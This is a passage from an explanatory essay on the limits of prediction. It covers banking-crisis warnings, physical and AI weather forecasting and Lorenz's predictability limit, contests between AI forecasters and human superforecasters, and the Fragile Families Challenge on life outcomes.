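In 2020 Kristina Bluwstein of the Bank of England and colleagues tested machine learning on banking crises, using data for 17 countries going back to 1870. Most of their models outperformed logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. The most useful warning signs were fast growth in credit and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. But in a 2019 study using 45 years of data, Johannes Beutel of Germany's Bundesbank and colleagues found that machine-learning models fitted past crises very closely but did worse than logistic regression at forecasting each crisis from earlier data alone.

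The shortage of crises probably explains much of this. Banking crises, like large earthquakes, give a flexible model few examples to learn from, and banking crises also tend to strike many countries at once. In the network study, by contrast, researchers could collapse the test network as often as they liked, and a machine-learning classifier trained on labeled examples caught every collapse in good time with no false alarms.

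Because crises are rare, false alarms are also hard to avoid, as they are with volcanoes. Suppose that a crisis begins in 4% of years, and that a model catches 80% of crises and raises a false alarm in 20% of ordinary years. Only about one alarm in seven will be followed by a crisis (0.032 / (0.032 + 0.192) ≈ 14%). That is more than three times the base rate, and it could justify making banks hold more capital, which is useful whether the crisis comes next year or in five years. But if the extra capital prevents the crisis, the warning will be recorded as a false alarm.

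## Weather forecasting, where more computing helped

Unlike a market, the atmosphere doesn't react to forecasts, but it is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin the forecast. Forecasts have still improved steadily. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports a gain of about one day per decade for forecasts three to ten days ahead, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005.

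Meteorologists usually measure forecasting skill with air pressure about five kilometers above sea level. They compare its predicted departures from normal with the actual ones, and call a forecast useful if the correlation is at least 60%. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best forecasts were useful by this standard for about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier.

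### Where the extra days came from

At the start of the twentieth century, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating future weather from the laws of physics. The equations give the rates at which wind, pressure, density and temperature change, so a forecaster who knows their present values can calculate later ones in small steps. This takes so much arithmetic that computers could not handle the full equations until the 1970s. From the 1980s, computing power grew about tenfold every five years. Forecasters used the added power for finer grids and for ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that start from slightly different states and show how uncertain the outcome is.

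Better observations and methods also improved forecasts. Forecasting centers estimate the current state of the atmosphere by combining about 10 million observations a day with a recent forecast, a process called data assimilation. The Southern Hemisphere has few ground stations, and its forecasts were clearly worse than the Northern Hemisphere's until the late 1990s, when a new assimilation method made much better use of satellite data. The gap then almost disappeared. Faster computers alone can't explain this, because the same computers produced the forecasts for both hemispheres.

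Bauer and colleagues say the overall gain is difficult to divide among computing, observations and methods, because each depends on the others. The new assimilation method, for example, needed a lot of computing, and a better model lets forecasters use more of the observations.

They also describe a six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 that went badly wrong, in large part because observations were missing. Researchers traced much of the error to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast and kept that area close to its observed state, the error over Europe fell by about half.

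### The horizon formula

Suppose the starting error is δ and it grows exponentially at rate λ. After time t the error is δe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches a tolerable limit Δ, so the horizon T satisfies δe^(λT) = Δ, which gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

For example, suppose the starting error in wind speed is 1 meter per second, the largest tolerable error is 16, and errors double every two days. The error reaches that limit after four doublings, so the forecast horizon is 8 days. Halving the starting error to 0.5 extends the horizon to 10 days, and each further halving adds two more, however small the error already is. A 30-day forecast would require halving the original error 11 times, to about half a millimeter per second.

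Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving the current starting error would extend forecasts by about two days, so the two-day doubling time is realistic for errors of today's size. At that rate, one extra day requires cutting the starting error by about 29%. Computing power grew about a hundredfold in each decade that forecasts improved by a day. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay on what chaos implies for very capable AI, Heninger and Johnson (2023) suggest that forecasts improved steadily because forecasters applied exponentially more computing to an exponentially harder problem.

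### Lorenz's finite limit

The formula allows a horizon of any length if the starting error is small enough. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz was more pessimistic. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he proposed that some fluids obey deterministic laws but are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems." In these fluids, errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones, then spread to the large ones.

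The total time can be finite even if the error starts at an infinitely small scale. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from motions 1,000 kilometers across to motions twice that size, and each step at half the scale takes 63% as long. That ratio, 2^(−2/3), applies to a common kind of turbulence. The total time is

5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + ... = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

A forecaster who already knew every motion larger than a kilometer could gain only about two more hours by measuring everything smaller.

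This result depends on how the wind's energy is divided among motions of different sizes. If small motions have little enough energy, their errors don't grow faster than those in larger motions, and there may be no fixed limit on prediction. In the real atmosphere, energy drops steeply as motions get smaller, down to about 400 kilometers, and more gradually below that, so Lorenz's argument applies most clearly to the smaller motions. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* says the theory is widely accepted but the model behind it is less so, mainly because Lorenz combined equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy pattern that critics thought did not suit those equations.

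The familiar forecasting limit of about two weeks came from a different calculation. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere, and the limit was extrapolated from that rate.

Zhang's group tested the limit with a much better model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They ran ten forecasts from each of six starting dates and measured how quickly the forecasts diverged. When the starting conditions differed by as much as today's measurement errors, the forecasts had nothing useful in common after 10 to 12 days. When the differences were a tenth as large, the forecasts took 14 to 15 days to diverge that far. The tenfold cut therefore added three to five days, less than the 6.6 days given by the horizon formula with a two-day doubling time.

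The results closely fit the equation

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε),

where ε is the squared error as a share of its maximum. The constant a is the growth rate of large-scale errors, and b represents error that keeps arriving from small scales such as thunderstorms. Because of b, the error grows even if ε starts at zero. According to this equation, reducing the starting error below a tenth of today's level would add only hours or even minutes.

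The limit is shorter for smaller weather systems. It was less than three days for features under 200 kilometers across and less than ten days for those under 1,000.

These experiments compare a model with itself, so they assume that errors grow in the model as they do in the real atmosphere. They also cover only two short periods, one in winter and one in summer. A single pair of forecasts with a finer American model gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues think two weeks may be slightly optimistic, because better models will probably include more of the small disturbances that make errors grow. If they are right, gaining the remaining three to five days would take 30 to 50 years at the past rate of a day per decade.

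### AI weather models

Most AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physical model. During training, a neural network receives the state of the global atmosphere at one time and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. Training adjusts the network to reduce its error, typically the average squared or absolute difference from the reanalysis. To forecast ten days ahead, the network repeatedly uses its own output as its next input.

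*GraphCast* (2022) reports that its AI model produces a 10-day global forecast in under a minute and did significantly better than the most accurate conventional single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. By August 2026, AI models outperformed the best physical models on a wide range of common measures while using orders of magnitude less computing, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026). Leading forecasting centers are putting AI models into operation, though the models remain weak at forecasting extremes unlike anything in their training data.

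The reduction in computing applies to running the forecast. Most AI weather models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, still get their starting states from conventional data assimilation and their training data from decades of observations and physical modeling.

The models also succeeded with far less past data than an earlier estimate had suggested forecasting would require. That estimate, about 10^30 years of records, applied to an older method, which was to find a past day with nearly the same weather as today and see what followed. Neural networks could learn from the records that already existed because they don't have to match the whole atmosphere at once, and can apply what they learn about a storm in one region to storms in another.

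### The missing butterfly effect

The rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described is often called the butterfly effect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) made very small changes to the starting state of an AI model, Pangu-Weather. The resulting forecasts diverged far too slowly at first, which would wrongly suggest that weather has no predictability limit. When the starting errors were as large as those in today's forecasts, the model behaved much like a physical one.

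In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) extended the test to six AI models, using differences in starting conditions a thousandth the size of today's errors. In the most detailed physical model, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly in areas of heavy rain. None of the AI models reproduced this consistently. Some showed rapid growth, but it came from numerical noise, which disappeared in two of these models when the researchers ran them on a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four recent AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts still reproduced the rapid early growth poorly, although they correctly spread errors to larger scales.

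Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. A network can learn the average effect of thunderstorms on large weather systems without simulating the storms, so it avoids the errors the storms would amplify. Pangu-Weather has separate versions that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The one-hour version's errors grew more realistically, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. Part of that drop may simply be because the one-hour version has to reuse its own output 24 times as often.

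Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts, because real starting errors are much larger than the ones in their test. But the missing effect does make AI models a poor tool for measuring how far ahead anyone could predict the weather.

### Can forecasts reach 30 days?

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, argue that the two-week limit is wrong, at least for large weather systems. They ran GraphCast from a past date, compared the forecast with what had happened, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For a smaller set of starting times, with adjustments fitted to 32 days of weather, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5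 days.

The changes were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, so the improved starting states could plausibly have been the true ones. On average, the changes strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests the reanalysis underestimates. Vonich and Hakim conclude that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly. If so, the missing butterfly effect would not necessarily be a defect.

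However, the method requires knowing the weather it is supposed to predict. The 27.5 days of useful skill all fall within the 32 days used for fitting. When Vonich and Hakim used only the first 14 days for fitting, the advantage over ordinary forecasts disappeared near day 30, about 16 days after the fitting period ended. An ordinary forecast started on day 14 might do nearly as well.

Four days ahead, the new starting states reduced Pangu-Weather's error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which may explain some of the difference, but many of the changes probably compensated for faults in GraphCast.

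Their next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), strengthened this objection. They adjusted GraphCast itself, instead of the starting state, to fit each ten-day period. This reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced it by 87%. A close fit therefore does not show that they had found the atmosphere's true starting state, and they now say the result makes their 30-day interpretation less certain.

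Some of the corrections probably fixed real errors in the starting state. When Vonich and Hakim accepted changes to that state only if both models improved, Pangu-Weather's gain rose from 14% to 21%. A prospective test would require finding better starting states using only observations available on the day of the forecast, and nobody has yet shown how to do that for a 30-day forecast.

### What forecasters have that seismologists lack

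Meteorologists know the main equations that govern the atmosphere, although they have to approximate clouds and other small-scale processes. They can also measure much of the atmosphere directly or by satellite. Seismologists are still unsure how a large rupture begins, and they can rarely measure the stress on a fault.

Weather forecasters also learn from their mistakes much faster than seismologists do. A center that issues two global forecasts a day can check more than 7,000 in a decade. Many of these aren't independent because they cover the same weather systems, but researchers can still soon tell whether a change to the model helps. Seismologists at Parkfield waited 38 years between one magnitude 6 earthquake and the next.

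A neural network can learn weather from reanalysis data, which provide a nearly complete picture of the atmosphere every few hours, covering 40 years. An earthquake catalog lists when and where faults broke, but there is no comparable record of the stress on those faults beforehand.

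## AI systems that forecast world events

Politics has no records as complete as those that AI weather models learn from, and nobody has equations that predict when a coup will happen. People still forecast elections, wars and interest rates with some skill, and researchers call people with a measured record of unusual accuracy superforecasters. Two organizations run regular contests that compare AI systems with top human forecasters. The humans were clearly ahead in 2025, but by late 2026 the results no longer showed which side was better.

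The contests are prospective, and each has dozens or hundreds of questions, so they produce evidence much faster than earthquakes or crashes do. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, says most claims of parity relied on retrospective tests. These are weaker evidence because a language model may have read about the events during training, so the test can measure memory instead of foresight.

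### How the systems work

The forecasters are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, usually with extra software that guides them through research. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe two designs in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The AI company xAI gave its Grok model the question, search tools and a way to run code, had it make eight forecasts, and averaged them. The startup Cassi built a system that breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

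One contest included the question of whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March 2026. Useful sub-questions might include how long companies usually take to prepare such a filing and whether OpenAI had hired banks. The contest organizers also instruct their own bots to consider what will happen if nothing changes, and remind them that the world usually changes slowly.

Averaging forecasts helps because errors partly cancel. Suppose one forecast of an event is 60%, another is 80%, and the event happens. The squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, but the averaged forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. For any two forecasts p and q, the squared error of the averaged forecast is lower than the average of their squared errors by (p − q)²/4, whether or not the event happens. But weak forecasters can make an average less accurate. In one 2026 contest,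 a team of the ten best bots did far better than a team of all 274.

Using more research sources also seems to help. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. It also estimates that good supporting software helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model.

These systems are fast and cheap. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes using a system from FutureSearch to estimate the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, the system produced an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources. A system from a rival company, Preseen, estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%. The agreement between these forecasts is weak evidence that they are right,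 since they could all be based on similar information.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, thinks AI's main advantage is its capacity for research. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

### How ForecastBench and Metaculus keep score

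The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which publishes 500 questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them from regularly updated data, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* One of these was whether a measure of expected inflation would rise within a year. The other half, called market questions, come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability.

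ForecastBench adjusts its Brier scores for question difficulty, because forecasters who join at different times answer different questions. On market questions, the main contest subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If the market probability is 80% and the event happens, the market's error is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has an error of 0.01 and an adjusted score of −0.03. A score of zero means the forecaster was as accurate as the market.

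Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros. A team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. The head-to-head score on such a question is

100 × ln(p_bots / p_Pros),

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what happened. An average of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the Pros did.

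### From a clear gap to near parity

In October 2025, the best language model on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, had scored 0.131. Bots also clearly trailed human forecasters at Metaculus, where the bot team averaged −20.0 against the Pros in the second quarter of 2025, with a 95% range of −28.6 to −11.4. This was no better than in 2024, when the bots scored −11.3 and −8.9 in two contests.

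By January 2026, systems from xAI and Cassi had reduced the ForecastBench gap to 0.017. The best models had been improving by about 0.015 a year, so Bastani and colleagues expected parity around November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, so if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these differences is significant at the usual 5% level, but that does not show that the forecasters are equally accurate. The evidence for parity is better for Cassi's system than for the other three, which could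 easily be somewhat worse than the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

People and bots also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a Preseen bot came third. In July, Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. On 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading, and bots held five of the top ten places. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Cup for the first time. Luck matters a great deal in a contest with many entrants and so few questions. After coming third in spring, Preseen's bot was about 40th midway through the summer.

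The team contests give better evidence of average ability. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots had an average score of −1.25 in the spring, with a 95% range of −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros led by only 0.26 points per question in the summer contest. The p-value was 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the result is consistent with a true lead of about six points for either side. Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

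### The 2024 human baseline

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares the latest AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the comparison. The superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. In an earlier randomized trial, teams consistently did better than individuals. Good Judgment also argues that many market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are unlike the problems that governments and companies need help with.

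The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters and the newest systems have not answered any of the same questions, so on market questions ForecastBench compares each group with the market price at the time. ForecastBench therefore understates the newest systems' ability if markets have become more accurate since 2024, because the standard is harder, and overstates it if markets have become less accurate.

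Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and bots answer the same new questions each season. It also found near parity in 2026, so the old baseline probably doesn't explain most of the ForecastBench result. But the Metaculus Pros are a team only in that Metaculus combines their forecasts, and Metaculus questions resolve within months. Neither contest shows how AI would compare with people who discuss their forecasts and revise them over a long period.

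The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. As of early December it does not appear to have published any results.

### Forecasting better than the market price

ForecastBench gives systems in its main contest a market price for each market question, so they can do well by repeating that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the price and re-evaluates the forecast when the two differ a lot, which improved its score by nearly 0.01 Brier points. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

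*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measured how much the market price contributes to AI forecasts. ForecastBench now reports results on the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always saying 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. On market questions, ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9.

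Dominus then compared 527 forecasters with the market; 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.017) did. Dominus considers the uncorrected figures fair because other people had already singled out these two. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out its system for scoring well on much the same questions.

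The test was also stricter than Dominus's summary suggests. According to the summary, nobody beat the price they were shown, but the calculation used the price on the day forecasts were due, about ten days later. The later price was more accurate by 0.0076 Brier points on average, so a system that copied the price in its prompt would have lost to it. Cassi and the superforecasters would have had larger leads against the older price. Most systems clearly added little to the market price, but the best forecasters may have known something it didn't reflect.

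Two smaller comparisons offer very weak evidence that people can still improve on markets. The Financial Times tested an AI system on past decisions by the US Federal Reserve and found that it matched the market, partly by relying on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters did better, but it cites one correct forecast of an event that everyone thought likely. In September 2025, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, and the market gave it a little over 90%.

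Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket across 16 races. Alaska was still undecided, but the superforecasters would stay ahead whoever won there. But they had been more confident in Democratic candidates than Polymarket was in several states, and Democrats did well nationally, so the 16 results are far from independent.

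### Profits on Kalshi

Few systems can beat market prices, but some owners report large profits. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander retells one founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The money would have had to grow nearly fivefold every month, on average. Alexander identifies the company as Preseen and believes the story.

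If the account is accurate, luck is a poor explanation. At fair prices, a person who starts with $35 and adds no more money has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance (35/2,000,000) of reaching $2 million, however they bet. Among a million such gamblers, up to 17 might succeed by luck, but among a few hundred AI developers, probably none would.

A trader also has a much easier task than a ForecastBench contestant, who loses points for skipping questions. On about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little to correct. A trader can skip those markets and bet only where the price looks wrong. People can do this too, but may spend hours finding and studying one mispriced market, and can often bet only a few thousand dollars before the price moves. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The profits may therefore reflect speed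 and persistence more than exceptional judgment.

Alexander asked the founder whether the AI could repeat its rate of return over the next seven months, which would turn $2 million into more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar systems were competing for the rest. Reflexivity also limits the profits, since each bet moves the price toward the AI's forecast.

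### Conditional questions

Most contest questions are about whether something will happen. Decision-makers more often want to know what will happen if they choose one option over another. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand what a condition meant. Experts told Alexander that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but that they expected gradual improvement. They were working on a new test, so the size of the gap in late 2026 is uncertain.

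Conditional forecasts are slow to test because a question has no answer if its condition never occurs. If each condition has a 20% chance, 100 questions will produce only about 20 results. A correct conditional forecast can also mislead a decision-maker. Suppose a recession has a 50% chance, and the opposition wins 80% of elections held in a recession and 40% of the others. The chance of a recession is then 67% if the opposition wins and 25% if it loses, even if the election has no effect on the economy.

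A causal forecast would estimate the effect of the election itself, but nobody can observe both outcomes in the real world. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. They can test whether an AI distinguishes causes from correlations in the game, though this may be much easier than in an economy.

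AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, as have human superforecasters. De Neufville adds that the AI systems fail to read some web pages, make mistakes with probability and are sometimes overconfident. Fixing those faults would probably improve their scores even if the underlying models stayed the same.

### Whether people are already near the ceiling

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought irreducible error was high in this field and human performance was "essentially near that limit." They reasoned that AI can far surpass people at chess because human limitations matter much more there.

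Alexander, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, disagrees but calls the prediction hard to refute. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the chance that AI will far surpass top human forecasters at about 70%. Daniel Reeves, who is more skeptical, cites a 2010 study he coauthored, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football games and 6% on film revenues.

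Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep games uncertain, for example by limiting what teams can spend on players. In the football data, markets beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus questions, which are mostly about geopolitics, professional forecasters beat the same baseline by about 0.13. We can therefore infer little about geopolitics from a limit on football forecasting, although the larger figure doesn't show how much better geopolitical forecasts could get.

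Alexander also estimates where the ceiling might be, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, professionals about 35 and perfect foresight about 100. The estimates assume that AI will improve on the best people by as much as one of three earlier advances:

| Assumed size of AI's advance | Ceiling | Average probability given to what happens, on questions the market puts at 50% |
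|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| An elite forecasting team over ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| The best chess programs over human champions | 85 | 62% |

These figures are useful for judging what an advance would be worth, but they are poor evidence that one will happen. Each calculation assumes that AI can outperform the best people, which is the point in dispute. Alexander also calls some of the conversions between scales rough guesses.

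There is firmer evidence that forecasts can still improve a little. The Pros and the bots scored almost equally in spring 2026 but did well on different questions, so their forecasts must have differed. By the averaging formula, combining two equally accurate sets of forecasts lowers the Brier score by 0.0025 if they typically differ by 10 percentage points, and by 0.01 if they differ by 20. The best achievable accuracy must therefore be somewhat higher than either team's, though an improvement that small is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

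Parity fits either view, because AI should reach about the human level whether people are near the ceiling or far below it. AI should then level off in the first case and keep improving in the second. The bots' gain between the spring and summer Metaculus contests was too small to distinguish from chance, so it can't show whether progress is slowing.

ForecastBench results from the next year or two should give better evidence of whether people are near the limit of predictability. If they are, the best systems' scores should stay close to the superforecasters' 0.081. If scores instead keep falling by about 0.016 a year, they will reach about 0.05 two years after the systems match the superforecasters. The new superforecaster round should make the comparison more reliable.

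The advances in Alexander's table correspond to leads of roughly 4 to 12 points per question on Metaculus, if the AI's probabilities are reliable and the Pros are about as accurate as the market. For example, an AI that forecasts 64% on half of the questions and 36% on the rest assigns an average probability of 54% to the actual outcome, which earns it about 4 points more per question than someone who always forecasts 50%. Given the standard errors of the 2026 contests, a 12-point lead would probably be detectable in a single season, but a 4-point lead might take several.

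A large and lasting AI lead over well-equipped human teams would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, provided everyone agreed beforehand on what counts as "meaningfully" better. A plateau near the human level would be harder to interpret, because AI forecasters learn mostly from human writing and often consult human market prices. They could stall there even if much better forecasts were possible.

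## Which fields reward more intelligence and computing

AI has caught up with top human forecasters on world events and greatly reduced the computing needed for good weather forecasts, but it has barely improved on ETAS for earthquakes. Much of this gap comes from differences between the fields themselves. Five properties matter most: whether anyone can measure the present state, how fast errors grow, how many past events are available to learn from, how quickly someone can check an answer, and whether the target reacts to the forecast.

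### Eight fields compared

The table adds three fields to the ones already described. Life outcomes are things like a child's school grades years from now. Protein structure is the shape a chain of amino acids folds into, which biologists want to predict from the order of the amino acids. Mathematics shows what intelligence can do when no information is missing, though it isn't forecasting.

| Field | Can anyone measure the present state? | How fast do errors grow? | Past events to learn from | Time to check an answer | Does the target react? | Gains from intelligence and computing so far |
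|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Hardly; stress at depth is unknown | Unknown | Many small, few large | Days for aftershocks, decades for large earthquakes on one fault | No | Large for detection, small for forecasting |
| Eruptions | Partly, with instruments nearby | Unknown | Few per volcano | Days to decades | No | Modest; sensors have helped more |
| Crashes | Prices yes, traders' plans no | Unknown | Few | Months to years | Strongly | Small for public predictions |
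| Weather | Mostly | They double in about two days | 40 years of nearly complete records | Days | No | Large, with a limit near two weeks |
| World events | Partly | Varies | Many, but few alike | Weeks to years | Sometimes | AI roughly matches top forecasters |
| Life outcomes | Partly, through surveys | Unknown | A few thousand families | Years | Sometimes | Small |
| Protein structure | Yes, the amino-acid sequence | Matters little for the final shape | Over 100,000 known structures | Often months in a laboratory | No | Very large |
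| Mathematics | Yes, the problem is complete as stated | One bad step ruins a proof, but a checker can find it | A large literature | Hours or days for a formal proof | No | Very large |

Eruptions and earthquakes are similar in most columns of the table. The main difference is that volcanologists can put instruments close to the magma, which suggests that measurement matters more than most of the other properties.

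Several fields in the table don't fit a simple rule that favorable properties bring high returns. Weather has the fastest known error growth in the table, yet computing improved forecasts for decades because meteorologists started far from the limit set by chaos. Markets have excellent data, but traders erase predictable patterns by trading on them. World events look unpromising in nearly every column, yet AI reached the human level in forecasting them, probably because people face the same obstacles.

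Protein structure is also unusual because the final shape can be predicted without simulating how the protein folds. A full simulation would take an enormous amount of computing, because a folding protein passes through a huge number of intermediate shapes. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, instead predicts the final shape from patterns in known structures. Weather forecasters usually have to predict the intermediate states too, because people want to know the weather on a particular day.

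The table shares a weakness with the search for earthquake precursors. The outcomes in the last column were known before anyone chose the five properties, and with eight fields and five properties, some pattern will nearly always appear. A fairer test would rate a new field on the five properties before anyone had tried AI on it.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best evidence on predicting life outcomes comes from a contest organized by the Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues. It used surveys of thousands of American families with children born around 2000, conducted repeatedly from birth to age 9 and again at age 15. The organizers gave 160 teams the earlier surveys and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. They showed the teams the outcomes for some families and scored their predictions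 for others.

For grades, the teams had 12,942 variables and 2,121 children to learn from. The best entry had an R² of 0.19. This skill score is 1 minus the model's squared error divided by the squared error of predicting the average for everyone, so the typical error was only about 10% smaller than when predicting the average (√0.81 = 0.90). *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff* (Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues, 2019), by the team that won for those three outcomes, reports that the team's predictions were at most 20% better than predicting the average.

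Princeton Insights' *How predictable are life trajectories?* (2020) reports that the best entries were only marginally better than the organizers' benchmark, an ordinary regression on four variables that an expert had chosen. In a commentary on the contest, Garip (2020) noted that all the models did rather poorly regardless of method. The organizers also found that errors depended much more on which family a team was predicting than on the technique it used.

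A shortage of examples probably held back the 160 teams more than a lack of ingenuity did. They all worked from the same few thousand families, so a shortage would have limited every method. If ingenuity had been the main problem, some teams would probably have done much better than the rest.

A prediction with a low R² can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the contest's R² values are hard to compare because the outcomes had different base rates. In the training data, 6% of the families had been evicted. Suppose a model divided families into two equal groups, one with a 2% risk of eviction and the other with a 10% risk. Its R² would be about 0.03 (0.04² / (0.06 × 0.94)), but a city with money to help half the families could reach five in six of those facing eviction by helping the higher-risk group.

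### Why grades were hard to predict

A later study separated the possible reasons. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²],

where Y is the outcome, X is everything the survey recorded about a child, and f(X) is the prediction. The first part is irreducible error, the variation among children whose survey answers are identical. The second is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average for such children. For example, suppose two children have identical answers, and one has a grade average of 3.5 and the other 2.5. The best prediction for both is 3.0, which leaves a squared error of 0.25. An algorithm that predicts 3.2 adds a learning error of 0.04, for a total of 0.29.

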